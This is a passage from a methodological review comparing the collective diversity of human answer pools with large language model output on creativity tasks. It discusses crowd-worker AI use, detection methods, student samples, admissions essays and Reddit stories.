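### A hundred thousand volunteers

The largest human sample in this literature came from the DAT's own website rather than a crowd platform. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 100,000 people who had visited the site after hearing about it from news articles, social media or other people. The researchers selected equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers from each of five age groups. Two fifths of the sample were 50 or older, so it covers older people much better than the Prolific pool does.

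The sample is narrower in other respects. Just under 80,000 of the volunteers lived in the United States, and the rest lived in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. They also chose to take a creativity test, so they may have been more interested in wordplay than most people.

The sample is large enough to give a precise average score for volunteers like these. If scores have a standard deviation of six points, the average of 100,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.02 points, compared with 0.6 for 102 scores. Any remaining doubt about how models compare with these volunteers on average comes from the models or the test.

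Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues collected 500 lists from each model. GPT-4 scored higher than the average volunteer, GeminiPro scored about the same, and GPT-4-turbo scored lower than GPT-4. In a wider comparison that included models released up to June 2025, several beat the human average, but none beat the average of the top half of the volunteers.

This last result is weaker than it may sound. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half lies 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, at about the 79th percentile. A model can therefore outscore three quarters of people and still score below the top half's average. At its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72 per cent of the volunteers' scores. The comparison also selects people for their high scores but includes all of a model's valid answers. Some of those people will have scored high by luck and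 would score lower on a second attempt.

Patel and colleagues cite another large comparison, a 2026 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, in which 9,198 people scored slightly higher on average than models on the DAT. This differs slightly from the previous result, and with samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of models and the selection of people are more plausible explanations.

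Neither average measures how varied people are as a group, because each DAT score is calculated from a single list. In their main text, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues do not report distances between different people's lists, but they report how often words recur across lists. GPT-4-turbo used "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists, and GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70 per cent. The volunteers' most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of their lists.

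At these rates, two lists from GPT-4-turbo would both contain "ocean" at least 81 per cent of the time, whereas two volunteers would both name "car" about once in 5,000 pairs. This difference is far larger than the one Wenger and Kenett found on the same test, probably partly because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues counted repeated words within a single model, while Wenger and Kenett compared different models. It is probably also larger because a word count treats "ocean" and "sea" as entirely different, while an embedding places them close together.

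GPT-4 repeated words less often at higher temperature settings, which make its choice of each word more random, and its DAT scores also rose. But more randomness does not necessarily mean more creativity. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the DAT is a valid test of creativity in models, and includes a program that picks random dictionary words as a baseline. Such a program could produce unrelated words within each list and different words in every list without having any ideas.

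Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could measure the volunteers' collective diversity directly. A random sample of a few thousand lists would be enough. They could also compare age groups and countries, although the mixing formula limits how much differences between countries can add to the total. With an American share of 80 per cent, differences between Americans and everyone else add 0.16 × d², and d² is probably small between countries that share a language.

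## AI-written and careless answers in human samples

When paid workers copy answers from a chatbot, those answers are counted as human. Chatbot answers tend to resemble one another, so they lower the measured diversity of the human sample and make the gap in diversity between models and people look smaller than it is. Random, misspelt or off-task answers raise measured diversity and make the gap look larger, because an embedding usually places them far from the other answers.

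### How often paid workers use chatbots

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate of how often crowd workers submit AI-written text. In June 2023, the researchers paid 44 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 that the workers submitted. It labelled 21 of them (46 per cent) as synthetic, or 15 (33 per cent) at a stricter threshold. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent intervals for the two estimates together run from 20 to 61 per cent.

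A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 Prolific workers and again estimated that about a third used a model. Summarising an abstract in a hundred words is tedious, and a chatbot can do it easily, so workers probably use models less on a test that asks for ten nouns.

In a survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34 per cent of participants on a crowd platform reported using language models to help with open-ended survey questions. This is close to the earlier figures, but it counts everyone who uses a model for such questions, even if only sometimes. The share of chatbot answers in a typical study could therefore be well below a third.

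The more recent *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined how people typed their answers in three Prolific studies, run between May and July 2025 with 928 participants. A program flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then compared the keystrokes with the final text by hand. About 9 per cent of participants had submitted answers they could not have typed themselves, even though the studies had measures to deter this.

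In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe a Prolific pilot in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy questions to translate them or paste in their own notes, so this figure is an upper limit on AI use through copying and pasting. In the main study, where the researchers blocked copying and pasting, only 4.7 per cent tried to do either.

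These estimates all concern people who get help. A program that completes a survey by itself is a separate problem, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. They are replying to Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who built such a program and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints his summary. Rothschild and colleagues argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

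Westwood's program shows that the fraud is possible, but not how common it is. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his co-authors recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Their checks flagged 11 to 16 per cent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 per cent anywhere else. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites this result in an open letter that questions whether the problem is as widespread as the current debate implies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors.

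*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found far higher rates. The share of participants who failed its AI tests ranged from 6 to 41 per cent across seven platforms, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Carelessness may explain some of the difference, since someone who is barely reading at home might fail a test they would pass in a laboratory. For creativity studies on Prolific, people who use a chatbot while answering still seem a bigger concern than fully automated respondents.

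### How far to trust detection

Detecting AI writing from the text alone has never been reliable on unfamiliar material. In 2023 the commercial detector GPTZero flagged only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was 97 to 99 per cent accurate, but they had trained it on one task and one chatbot's output.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on answers from three surveys that people had completed before 2020 and on AI versions of those answers. Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. When a model had written the answer from the question alone, the best detector scored between about 0.8 and 0.93. When a model had only polished a person's answer, the best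 score on each survey was between 0.64 and 0.74. When a model imitated a particular respondent throughout the survey, the best detectors averaged 0.61.

Wang and colleagues did better by looking at a respondent's answers together. The imitations gave answers that were too even in length, for instance, and filled in optional questions that people skip. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of people, this method caught 27.7 per cent of the imitations, while the best existing detectors caught 12 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 respondents were imitations, the new method would remove about 28 of them and 45 real people.

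Other kinds of evidence often conflict. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text, which only a program would normally read, asking for the word "hazelnut". Sixteen participants included it, but only two of them had low scores on a standard bot detector. In the prevention experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, 31 workers had finished impossibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's website, and only 11 of them admitted using ChatGPT. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* is by researchers who had earlier suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific data sets. They now accept a critic's argument that those patterns don't establish this.

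In Gordon's tests, Prolific's own checker caught all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. With only 124 human surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be a little over 2 per cent, which is higher than the detection rate on most platforms. Westwood also points out that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

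Screening out AI-written answers by their content can bias studies of diversity. The method in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares each answer with several model-written answers to the same question, and treats high cosine similarity as a sign of AI use. Using it to clean a human sample would be circular, because it would flag someone who thought of time as a river without any help, just because models write the same thing. Deleting such answers removes some of the most common human ideas, so people look more varied and less like models than they are. Keystrokes avoid this problem because they are evidence of how someone produced an answer, regardless of its content. The critics of *Artificial Hivemind* threw out their crowdsourced answers on suspicion of AI use. Whether they lost useful human data depends on whether they based that suspicion on what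 the answers said or on how they were produced.

### What contamination does to the human figure

Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries their classifier labelled synthetic had a homogeneity score of 45.6 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for those it labelled human. This supports the expected direction of the effect, but a classifier that detects typical ChatGPT phrasing will tend to select similar texts anyway.

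In an experiment reported in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had people write metaphors with or without AI help, then measured each metaphor's similarity to the average of the others on its topic. Among native English speakers, this similarity was 0.421 without AI, 0.457 when a model suggested ideas, and 0.426 when people thought of the metaphor and a model only helped them explain it. A worker who uses a chatbot only for grammar may therefore have little effect on a count of ideas.

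The mixing formula shows how much a given rate of AI use matters. Suppose that the average embedding distance is 0.80 between two genuine answers, 0.20 between two chatbot answers and 0.75 between one of each. If chatbots wrote 30 per cent of the answers, the measured diversity is

0.7² × 0.80 + 0.3² × 0.20 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.392 + 0.018 + 0.315 = 0.725

This fall of about 9 per cent is small because only 9 per cent of the pairs contain two chatbot answers. Most affected pairs contain one chatbot answer and one human answer. If the distance between chatbot and human answers were only 0.65, the fall would be 15 per cent, and it can't exceed about 17 per cent with these two diversities. With the original distances and the 9 per cent rate from the keystroke study, the fall is less than 2 per cent.

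Now suppose that 10 per cent of answers are noise, unrelated to each other or to anything else, so that every distance involving them is 1:

0.9² × 0.80 + 0.1² × 1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.648 + 0.010 + 0.180 = 0.838

That is a rise of nearly 5 per cent. Each percentage point of noise has a larger effect here than each percentage point of chatbot answers. The effect of noise is even larger on tasks where genuine answers are similar. If genuine answers averaged only 0.60 apart, as the Reddit stories did, the same noise would raise measured diversity by 13 per cent.

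The table adds a pool with both faults, and shows rho for a model whose own diversity is 0.20.

| Human pool | Measured diversity | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| All genuine | 0.800 | 0.25 |
| 30% chatbot | 0.725 | 0.28 |
| 10% noise | 0.838 | 0.24 |
| 30% chatbot and 10% noise | 0.766 | 0.26 |
| The same pool after removing only the noise | 0.711 | 0.28 |

The last two rows show that removing only the careless answers moves the figure further from the true value, because careless and chatbot-written answers bias it in opposite directions.

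None of this would close a gap like the one between 0.25 and 1. Chatbot answers raise rho, so they can't create such a gap, but they matter more for results near parity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given personality profiles, had a ratio of 0.960 on slogans. If 30 per cent of the human slogans had come from chatbots, with distances like those in the example, the true ratio would be about 0.87. Noise, unlike chatbot answers, could exaggerate a gap, but at 10 per cent it is too weak to account for most of the gaps measured so far.

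Ten per cent is a realistic rate for some sources of participants. In November 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 American adults online and asked what they would like politicians to know about their situation. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, classes 7 per cent of the answers as non sequiturs, 2 per cent as generic praise, 2 per cent as gibberish and 1 per cent as probable AI. The respondents came from a marketplace that pools participants from many sources. Gordon and his co-authors found that platforms with their own panels gave much better data than marketplaces, so the rate on Prolific is probably lower.

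Misspellings are easier to deal with. A misspelt "doorstop" is an ordinary idea, but a program may treat it as a new word. Wenger and Kenett corrected obvious misspellings by hand, while Koivisto and Grassini ran a spell-check and excluded answers they could not understand from their originality scores.

### What the safeguards cost

Answers from before 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot text. Models may have trained on public data of this kind, a risk that Wenger and Kenett note for the older samples they used as a check. This could make models' answers resemble those people's answers, but it can't change how much the people's answers differed from each other. A greater drawback is that researchers can only use prompts that people were given at the time. Old answers also come from people who had never read chatbot prose. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that everyday speech has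 shifted since ChatGPT appeared, and people today may have become more alike even when they write without AI.

For new data, the easiest measure is to ask participants not to use AI. Mechanical Turk and Prolific already prohibit AI tools, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, but a direct reminder still helps. In their second experiment, with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues combined such a request with showing the text as an image, and estimated AI use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Blocking copy and paste worked about as well as the image, but it removes one of the best signs of cheating. Workers who were asked directly kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, even in summaries that the classifier labelled human. The researchers found no significant effect on the homogeneity of those summaries, which is reassuring for anyone measuring diversity.

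Some experiments end the session when a participant leaves the browser tab. This catches people who open a chatbot in another tab, the most convenient way to consult one, but not people who use a phone. It also removes people who switch tabs to answer a message.

Attention checks are better at detecting careless people than at detecting AI. Moss reports in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud* that Westwood's program passed 99.8 per cent of them, so relying on them alone risks the partial cleaning in the table's last row. They also remove many usable answers. Pew's trap questions, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, flagged 18 per cent of the sample and cut problematic answers from 12 to 7 per cent. A commercial screening service cut them to 5 per cent but rejected nearly half of the respondents. By a rough calculation from these figures, four in five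 of the people it rejected had given an acceptable answer to the open-ended question. A literature review by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that strict exclusion can bias a sample by removing people prone to lapses of attention. If those people also have different ideas, the remaining pool will be less varied.

Researchers can use quality ratings to check whether a varied pool is merely incoherent. Dong and Yakura had 351 people rate metaphors for novelty, surprise, aptness and explanation quality, without telling them which ones involved AI. Incoherence can also inflate the measured diversity of model output. At a very high randomness setting, GPT-4o mini became more varied than the other simulations, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish. Ratings don't reveal chatbot use, however. Metaphors written with AI-supplied ideas scored higher on average,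 and the suspected cheats in the keystroke study outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Deleting every low-rated answer is also risky, since raters may mistake an unfamiliar idea for a bad one.

Supervised sessions, in a laboratory or on a video call, protect best against both AI-written and careless answers. But Rilla and colleagues note that recording people raises privacy concerns, and a person who has to answer aloud may give different answers from one who types. Gordon told Retraction Watch that in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones, and students are the easiest people for a university researcher to recruit in person.

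## Students and colleagues

University researchers can recruit students and colleagues quickly and watch them work, but these people have a lot in common. They tend to be close in age, to have spent many years in education and to live in the same place. Members of a class have also attended the same lectures and may have learned the same method for coming up with ideas. Such a sample leaves out most of the diversity that comes from differences between age groups, occupations and countries (d² in the mixing formula).

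A pool that is narrow in background can still give varied answers. Two students on the same course may have different families, hobbies and past jobs, and an open-ended prompt lets them draw on all of these.

### Eight colleagues and a hundred prompts

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NOVELTYBENCH*, a test of how varied models' answers are, and served as its human sample. The eight of them, all at Carnegie Mellon University, each answered 100 prompts that they had put together. These prompts were of four types: random choices ("roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many correct answers ("list a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and matters of opinion. Another 1,000 prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT and have no human answers.

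They counted two answers as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. They labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The main text gives the classifier's accuracy as 79 per cent, but an appendix gives 71 per cent. Susan Holm, one of the eight in the human pool, was also responsible for the labels used to train the classifier.

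The classifier sorts answers into groups by comparing each new answer with a random member of every existing group. It adds the answer to the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The score, distinct-*k*, is the number of groups after *k* answers.

Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models, all since superseded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers in ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. The highest averages came from two very small models, Gemma 2 2B (5.66) and Llama 3.2 1B (6.74). But Llama scored lower than GPT-4o on a second measure, which combines quality and variety.

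Eight people can give at most eight different answers, so comparing them with these ten-answer scores would favour the models. For the human comparison, Zhang and colleagues therefore collected only eight answers per prompt from three models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro). With ordinary repeated sampling, all three gave less varied answers than the people did. The paper shows the human score as a line on a chart but doesn't give the number in the text.

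The paper's broader claim, that the group was more varied than most state-of-the-art models, rests on a direct test of three models. It is probably true of the other large models too. A model's first eight answers can't contain more distinct ideas than all ten, so the different sample sizes can't explain why a score below three is low. The claim is less certain for the small models, because their averages cover all 1,100 prompts and people answered only 100 of those.

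For four prompts, Zhang and colleagues print all eight human answers and five from GPT-4o. The middle column of this table shows how many different answers five of the eight people would be expected to give, based on rarefaction, the correction for sample size described earlier.

| Prompt | Different answers, eight people | Expected from five people | Different answers, five from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
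| Name a dappled-grey filly | 8 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Name a Fields Medal winner | 7 | 4.6 | 2 |
| Roll a 20-sided die | 7 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Best car to get in 2023 | 8 | 5.0 | 1 |

GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota all five times, while the eight people named eight different cars. These prompts are illustrations and may show a larger gap than usual.

The gap nearly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues showed the models their earlier answers and asked for a different one each time. All three models then roughly matched people on variety, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro beat people on the combined measure. Telling the models to be unique without showing them their earlier answers helped only slightly. The models could evidently produce more answers than they usually gave, so the human advantage lies in what people say independently of each other.

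### Are eight colleagues a lower bound?

Zhang and colleagues describe themselves as a "rather homogeneous" group and expect their answers to give an approximate lower bound on human diversity. As the mixing formula showed, the bound holds if their group is no more varied than the average group of people. Whether their group meets this condition depends on the type of prompt.

The argument is most convincing for opinions. People at one American university probably choose from a similar range of cars, and a wider sample would include people who drive cars not sold in the United States. Responses to creative prompts may also vary more in a wider sample, since people from elsewhere would bring other names, settings and jokes.

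The argument that students and colleagues give a lower bound on human diversity is weaker for factual questions. People at a university known for computer science can probably name more winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, than most people can. The eight participants named seven winners between them. In a sample of the general public, many people might have no answer and the rest might repeat one or two famous names. An educated group's answers could easily be more varied than the public's on this question, in which case its score is not a lower bound.

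For random choices, who is in the group hardly matters. Eight rolls of a real 20-sided die produce 6.7 different numbers on average, and the eight people produced seven. A fair die is a better standard here than any human pool, because simulated rolls shouldn't repeat less often than real ones. Five real rolls would give about 4.5 different numbers, so GPT-4o's four is unremarkable, although all its rolls fell between 13 and 17.

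The eight also knew that the benchmark was meant to show how varied people are, and they had chosen the prompts because they expected varied answers. They may have skipped the first answer that came to mind. Their names for the filly included Oolong, Jumpy and Greg, which suggests that some of them were enjoying themselves. One person answered the question about 2023 with a 2025 car, which adds as much to a simple count of different answers as a sensible choice would.

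Using 100 prompts doesn't make up for having only eight people. If two of them like unusual answers, they can raise the score on every prompt. Eight colleagues who knew nothing about the project could have answered the same prompts. This would have separated the effect of a shared workplace from the effect of knowing the purpose. Without that comparison, "lower bound" is a reasonable guess for the opinion and creative writing prompts, but a poor description of the whole set.

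### Product ideas from a business class

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger group of people with similar training, 50 MBA students at a US university who took a course on product design and innovation in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. The students had to invent physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. One proposed a high-heeled shoe that converts into a comfortable walking shoe. They worked independently at first, then pooled several hundred ideas and rated each other's.

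Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 of these ideas, drawn at random, with 200 from GPT-4. GPT-4 generated half of its ideas from the same instructions the students received, and the other half from instructions that included six successful ideas from earlier classes. The average cosine similarity was 0.221 among the students' ideas, 0.414 among GPT-4's ideas without the examples and 0.428 with them. This gives a rho of 0.75 without the examples and 0.73 with them.

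Differences in writing style explain little of the gap. When a language model rewrote all 400 ideas, 80 per cent of the gap remained for the plain instructions and 90 per cent for the version with examples. Repeated contributions from one student should also matter little because, with about four ideas per student in the sample, fewer than 2 per cent of the human pairs share an author.

The students' ideas were far from uniform, even though they all took the same course and worked to the same brief and price limit. Terwiesch and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Kornish and Ulrich, who found that people working independently produce few duplicate ideas even within a narrowly defined topic. But the variety of the students' ideas isn't a safe lower bound for people in general. They had chosen a course on innovation, and their ideas competed in a tournament, so they may well have been more inventive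 than average.

GPT-4's individual ideas appealed more to potential buyers than the students' ideas did. College-age Americans recruited through Prolific put their chance of buying the average student idea at 40 per cent, compared with 46 and 49 per cent for the two sets from GPT-4. Only five of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from students. The students' ideas scored slightly higher on novelty, at 41 per cent of the maximum compared with 37 and 36 per cent for the GPT-4 sets.

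Some of the students' extra variety compared with GPT-4 came from product ideas that few people wanted. The more a student's idea differed from the most similar GPT-4 idea, the less likely people were to want to buy the product.

Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed data from three earlier studies, one of which used 42 Dutch students. The table gives average similarity for each comparison, with rho calculated from those figures. The contest entries appear twice because one data set covers problems and the other covers solutions.

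| Human pool | Task | Similarity, people | Similarity, model | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 US MBA students | New products | 0.221 | 0.414 (GPT-4) | 0.75 |
| 42 Dutch students | Alternative uses | 0.172 | 0.190 (GPT-3) | 0.98 |
| 151 US Prolific workers | Consequences of an imaginary event | 0.112 | 0.270 (GPT-4) | 0.82 |
| Contest entrants | Problems in reusing and recycling goods | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 (GPT-4) | 0.48–0.74 |
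| Contest entrants | Solutions to such problems | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 (GPT-4) | 0.52–0.71 |

The two groups of students rank between the most and least varied people in the table, but we can infer little about students from this because each group had a different task. The table does show that some groups have a much larger lead over GPT-4 than others. The contest entrants would have to lose at least a quarter of their diversity before GPT-4 matched them, whereas the Dutch students would have to lose only 2 per cent, and another class of students could easily differ by that much.

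The small Dutch gap may have more to do with the model than with the students. GPT-3 came out before developers routinely trained models to behave as helpful assistants, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that models with this training give less varied answers than earlier ones. Giving a later model the same task the students did would show which explanation is right.

### One list or many separate requests

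Later models came close to the MBA students as well. In this part of the study, Terwiesch and colleagues measured the students' diversity, defined as 1 minus average similarity, at 0.773. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.756, and Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek R1 both scored 0.752. These scores are 97 to 98% of the students' score, so the choice of class could determine whether people score higher than the models. A mixture of ideas from four developers' models scored 0.763, not significantly different from the students' score.

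These models had an advantage, though, because each wrote its ideas in lists of 100. A model can avoid repeating ideas already on its list, whereas the students first worked without seeing each other's ideas. When GPT-4o wrote lists, its diversity was 0.679, or 88 per cent of the students'. When it wrote one idea per session, with no record of the others, its diversity fell to 0.452, or 58 per cent of the same students'.

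The higher figure is relevant to a manager who requests a list of 100 ideas, while the lower one is closer to what a class will get if 50 students each ask on their own. In the test with eight colleagues, models also caught up only when they could see their earlier answers.

Asking a model for more ideas also brings its ideas closer to the students', but slowly. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

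### Two samples of university applicants

Unlike the other comparisons, those using college admission essays include two differently composed groups of people doing the same kind of writing. Applicants are alike in that most are about to leave school and all want a university place, but they write about their own lives and have a strong reason to stand out.

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev analysed 2,200 essays in three preregistered studies. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The difference grew as they added essays, and it persisted when they changed the prompts and the model's settings.

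Moon, Kronthal and colleagues varied the human sample in an earlier analysis from the same project, a preliminary notebook titled *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content* (2024). They drew 200 essays at random from an archive of about 50,000. They then drew another 200 spread almost evenly over six racial and ethnic groups, leaving out applicants who had listed more than one group. In the random sample, 39 per cent of the applicants were white only and 6 per cent were Black only, while in the even sample each group made up 15 to 17 per cent.

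They scored the essays on how far apart in meaning the words of a text are. To measure collective diversity, they combined between 2 and 34 essays, scored them together and recorded the gain over the average single essay. They then fitted this curve to the gains:

gain = *a* + *b* × ln(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of essays combined, and a larger *b* means that additional essays keep adding more. The last column below shows the gain at 34 essays, calculated from the fitted curves. All scores are multiplied by 1,000.

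| Essays | Average score, one essay | *a* | *b* | Gain from combining 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random applicants | 829.9 | 3.00 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Evenly spread applicants | 829.0 | 3.47 | 0.77 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | 826.9 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

Changing the human sample had a real but fairly small effect. The evenly spread applicants gained 1.1 points more than the random ones, while the random applicants gained 4.4 points more than GPT-4. GPT-4 gained 13 per cent as much as the random applicants and 11 per cent as much as the evenly spread ones, so the choice of applicants hardly changes its deficit.

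The single-essay scores don't show this difference between the pools. The evenly spread applicants scored slightly lower on average, though the gap could be due to chance. Their extra diversity appears only when the essays are considered together, as the mixing formula predicts for groups that differ from each other. This diversity may not come from race or ethnicity itself, since the two samples may also differ in income, region or family background.

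The notebook makes the difference look more certain than it is. Each line is fitted to 33 averages from repeated resamples of the same 200 essays, so its interval doesn't account for which applicants happened to be in the sample. Drawing several new samples of 200 from the archive would better show how much the human figure varies between samples. Essays from recent applicants would be less useful for this. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) estimates that applicants' use of language models rose sharply in 2024.

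### Varied words and repeated ideas

The usual result can reverse for vocabulary. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared essays by 240 people with 120 essays by four ChatGPT models, each of which was given the prompt 30 times. The essays addressed whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation, a question from a 2006–07 test of English as a foreign language. The model essays scored higher than the human ones on all six measures of word variety.

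Kendro and colleagues recruited Prolific workers aged 18 to 79, but their study is relevant to students because it tests whether education makes a difference. The sample included 30 L1 and 30 L2 writers of English at each of four levels: high school, bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate. The eight groups did not differ significantly in word variety, but with only 30 people in each, the study could have missed moderate differences. The result also does not show whether L2 writers have more varied ideas.

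One of the six measures is the share of different words in each run of 50 consecutive words, averaged over the essay. Whether a person or a model wrote the essay accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in this measure. The other measures cover length, the number of different words, how evenly the writer uses them, how often they overlap in meaning and how closely repetitions follow each other. Overlap in meaning was the only measure on which any human group came close to a model, and no human group differed significantly on it from ChatGPT-3.5 or 4.5.

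Like the DAT, all six measure variety *within* one text, so 30 essays could each score well and still make the same three arguments. Higher word variety therefore doesn't contradict the finding that each additional GPT-4 admission essay adds few new ideas.

Essays with a rich vocabulary can also be uniform in style. AJ Alvero and his team compared more than 150,000 applicants' essays with over 25,000 from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*. They counted features such as punctuation and pronouns, and found less variation among the AI essays than among the human ones. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that most comparisons look only at words or ideas and leave out structural features such as the depth of the argument.

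Word variety and idea variety may also be diverging among applicants. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements written before and after ChatGPT's release by 372,793 applicants to four US universities. The later statements used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. Researchers who measure vocabulary would therefore find a pool of recent applicants more diverse than an earlier pool, while researchers who compare ideas would find it less diverse.

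## Hobby writers and professional writers

Unlike most students and colleagues, writers have chosen to write, and editors or employers have also selected the professionals. Their individual stories are probably better than an average person's, but it is less obvious that a group of writers would produce more varied stories.

Experienced writers have read many stories about parachutes that fail to open, so they recognise the usual ending and avoid it. This should make the stories from a group of such writers more varied. But experts also share training and genre habits, which can fix their attention on one approach. In *Expertise as Mental Set* (1998), Jennifer Wiley gave people puzzles such as finding a word that goes with "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass", but people who knew a lot about baseball tended to get stuck on "home" and solved fewer of these puzzles than people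 who knew little about it. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith found that designers who saw an example before starting work copied its features, including its flaws. Writers who attended the same workshops might similarly rely on the same devices.

Writers can avoid the obvious ending and still be no more varied as a group. Suppose that 40 per cent of lay writers end the parachute story with the reserve parachute opening, and the rest each have a unique ending. Two randomly chosen lay writers will share an ending 16 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of professionals instead reveal that the narrator is already dead, and the rest each have a unique ending, the figure is the same. A judge who reads the stories one at a time may find the professionals more original, but their collective diversity is equal to that of the lay writers. A group can even be more original individually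 but less diverse collectively, as happened when Wenger and Kenett compared crowd workers with earlier participants on the DAT.

### Eighty-eight stories from Reddit

Much of the evidence on hobby writers comes from Reddit, including the 87 stories that Azad and Baten used. On Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, members write stories in reply to each other's prompts. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took 44 prompts from this forum, with two human stories for each, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. Four were large recent models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were mid-sized models with public weights, and three were versions of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, saved at different stages of its training.

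To measure similarity, a judge read a reference story and two other stories written for the same prompt, then picked the one whose narrative was closer to the reference. Human judges were instructed to consider themes, events and outcomes, and to ignore style, names and setting.

Two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 such comparisons and agreed on 86 per cent of them. When the reference came from a model, they preferred a different model's story to a human one 91 per cent of the time. When the reference was human, they chose the model's story over the other human story in 8 of 11 comparisons. Random choices would favour the models at least that strongly about one time in nine, so those 11 comparisons are weak evidence on their own.

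For larger samples, Thennal D K and Hatzel used three automatic methods. In the first, GPT-5 judged some comparisons directly. In the second, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome for other comparisons, and an embedding program compared the summaries. The third used a small model trained on GPT-5's judgements. The methods matched the human judges' decisions between 77 and 82 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the humans agreed with each other. All three depend on GPT-5, so they are not independent checks.

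The embedding method covered 53,240 comparisons among all ten models and the human writers. When the reference story was by a human, another human's story was closer to it than a model's only 30.8 per cent of the time. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model was closer to the reference than a competitor's 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

These percentages are not direct measures of diversity. In the notation of the mixing formula, the average distance between a human story and a model story is

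D_HM = (D_H + D_M + d²) / 2

where D_H and D_M are the diversities of human and model stories, and *d* is the distance between a typical human story and a typical model story. A model's story is therefore closer to a human reference, on average, than another human's story is when

D_M + d² < D_H

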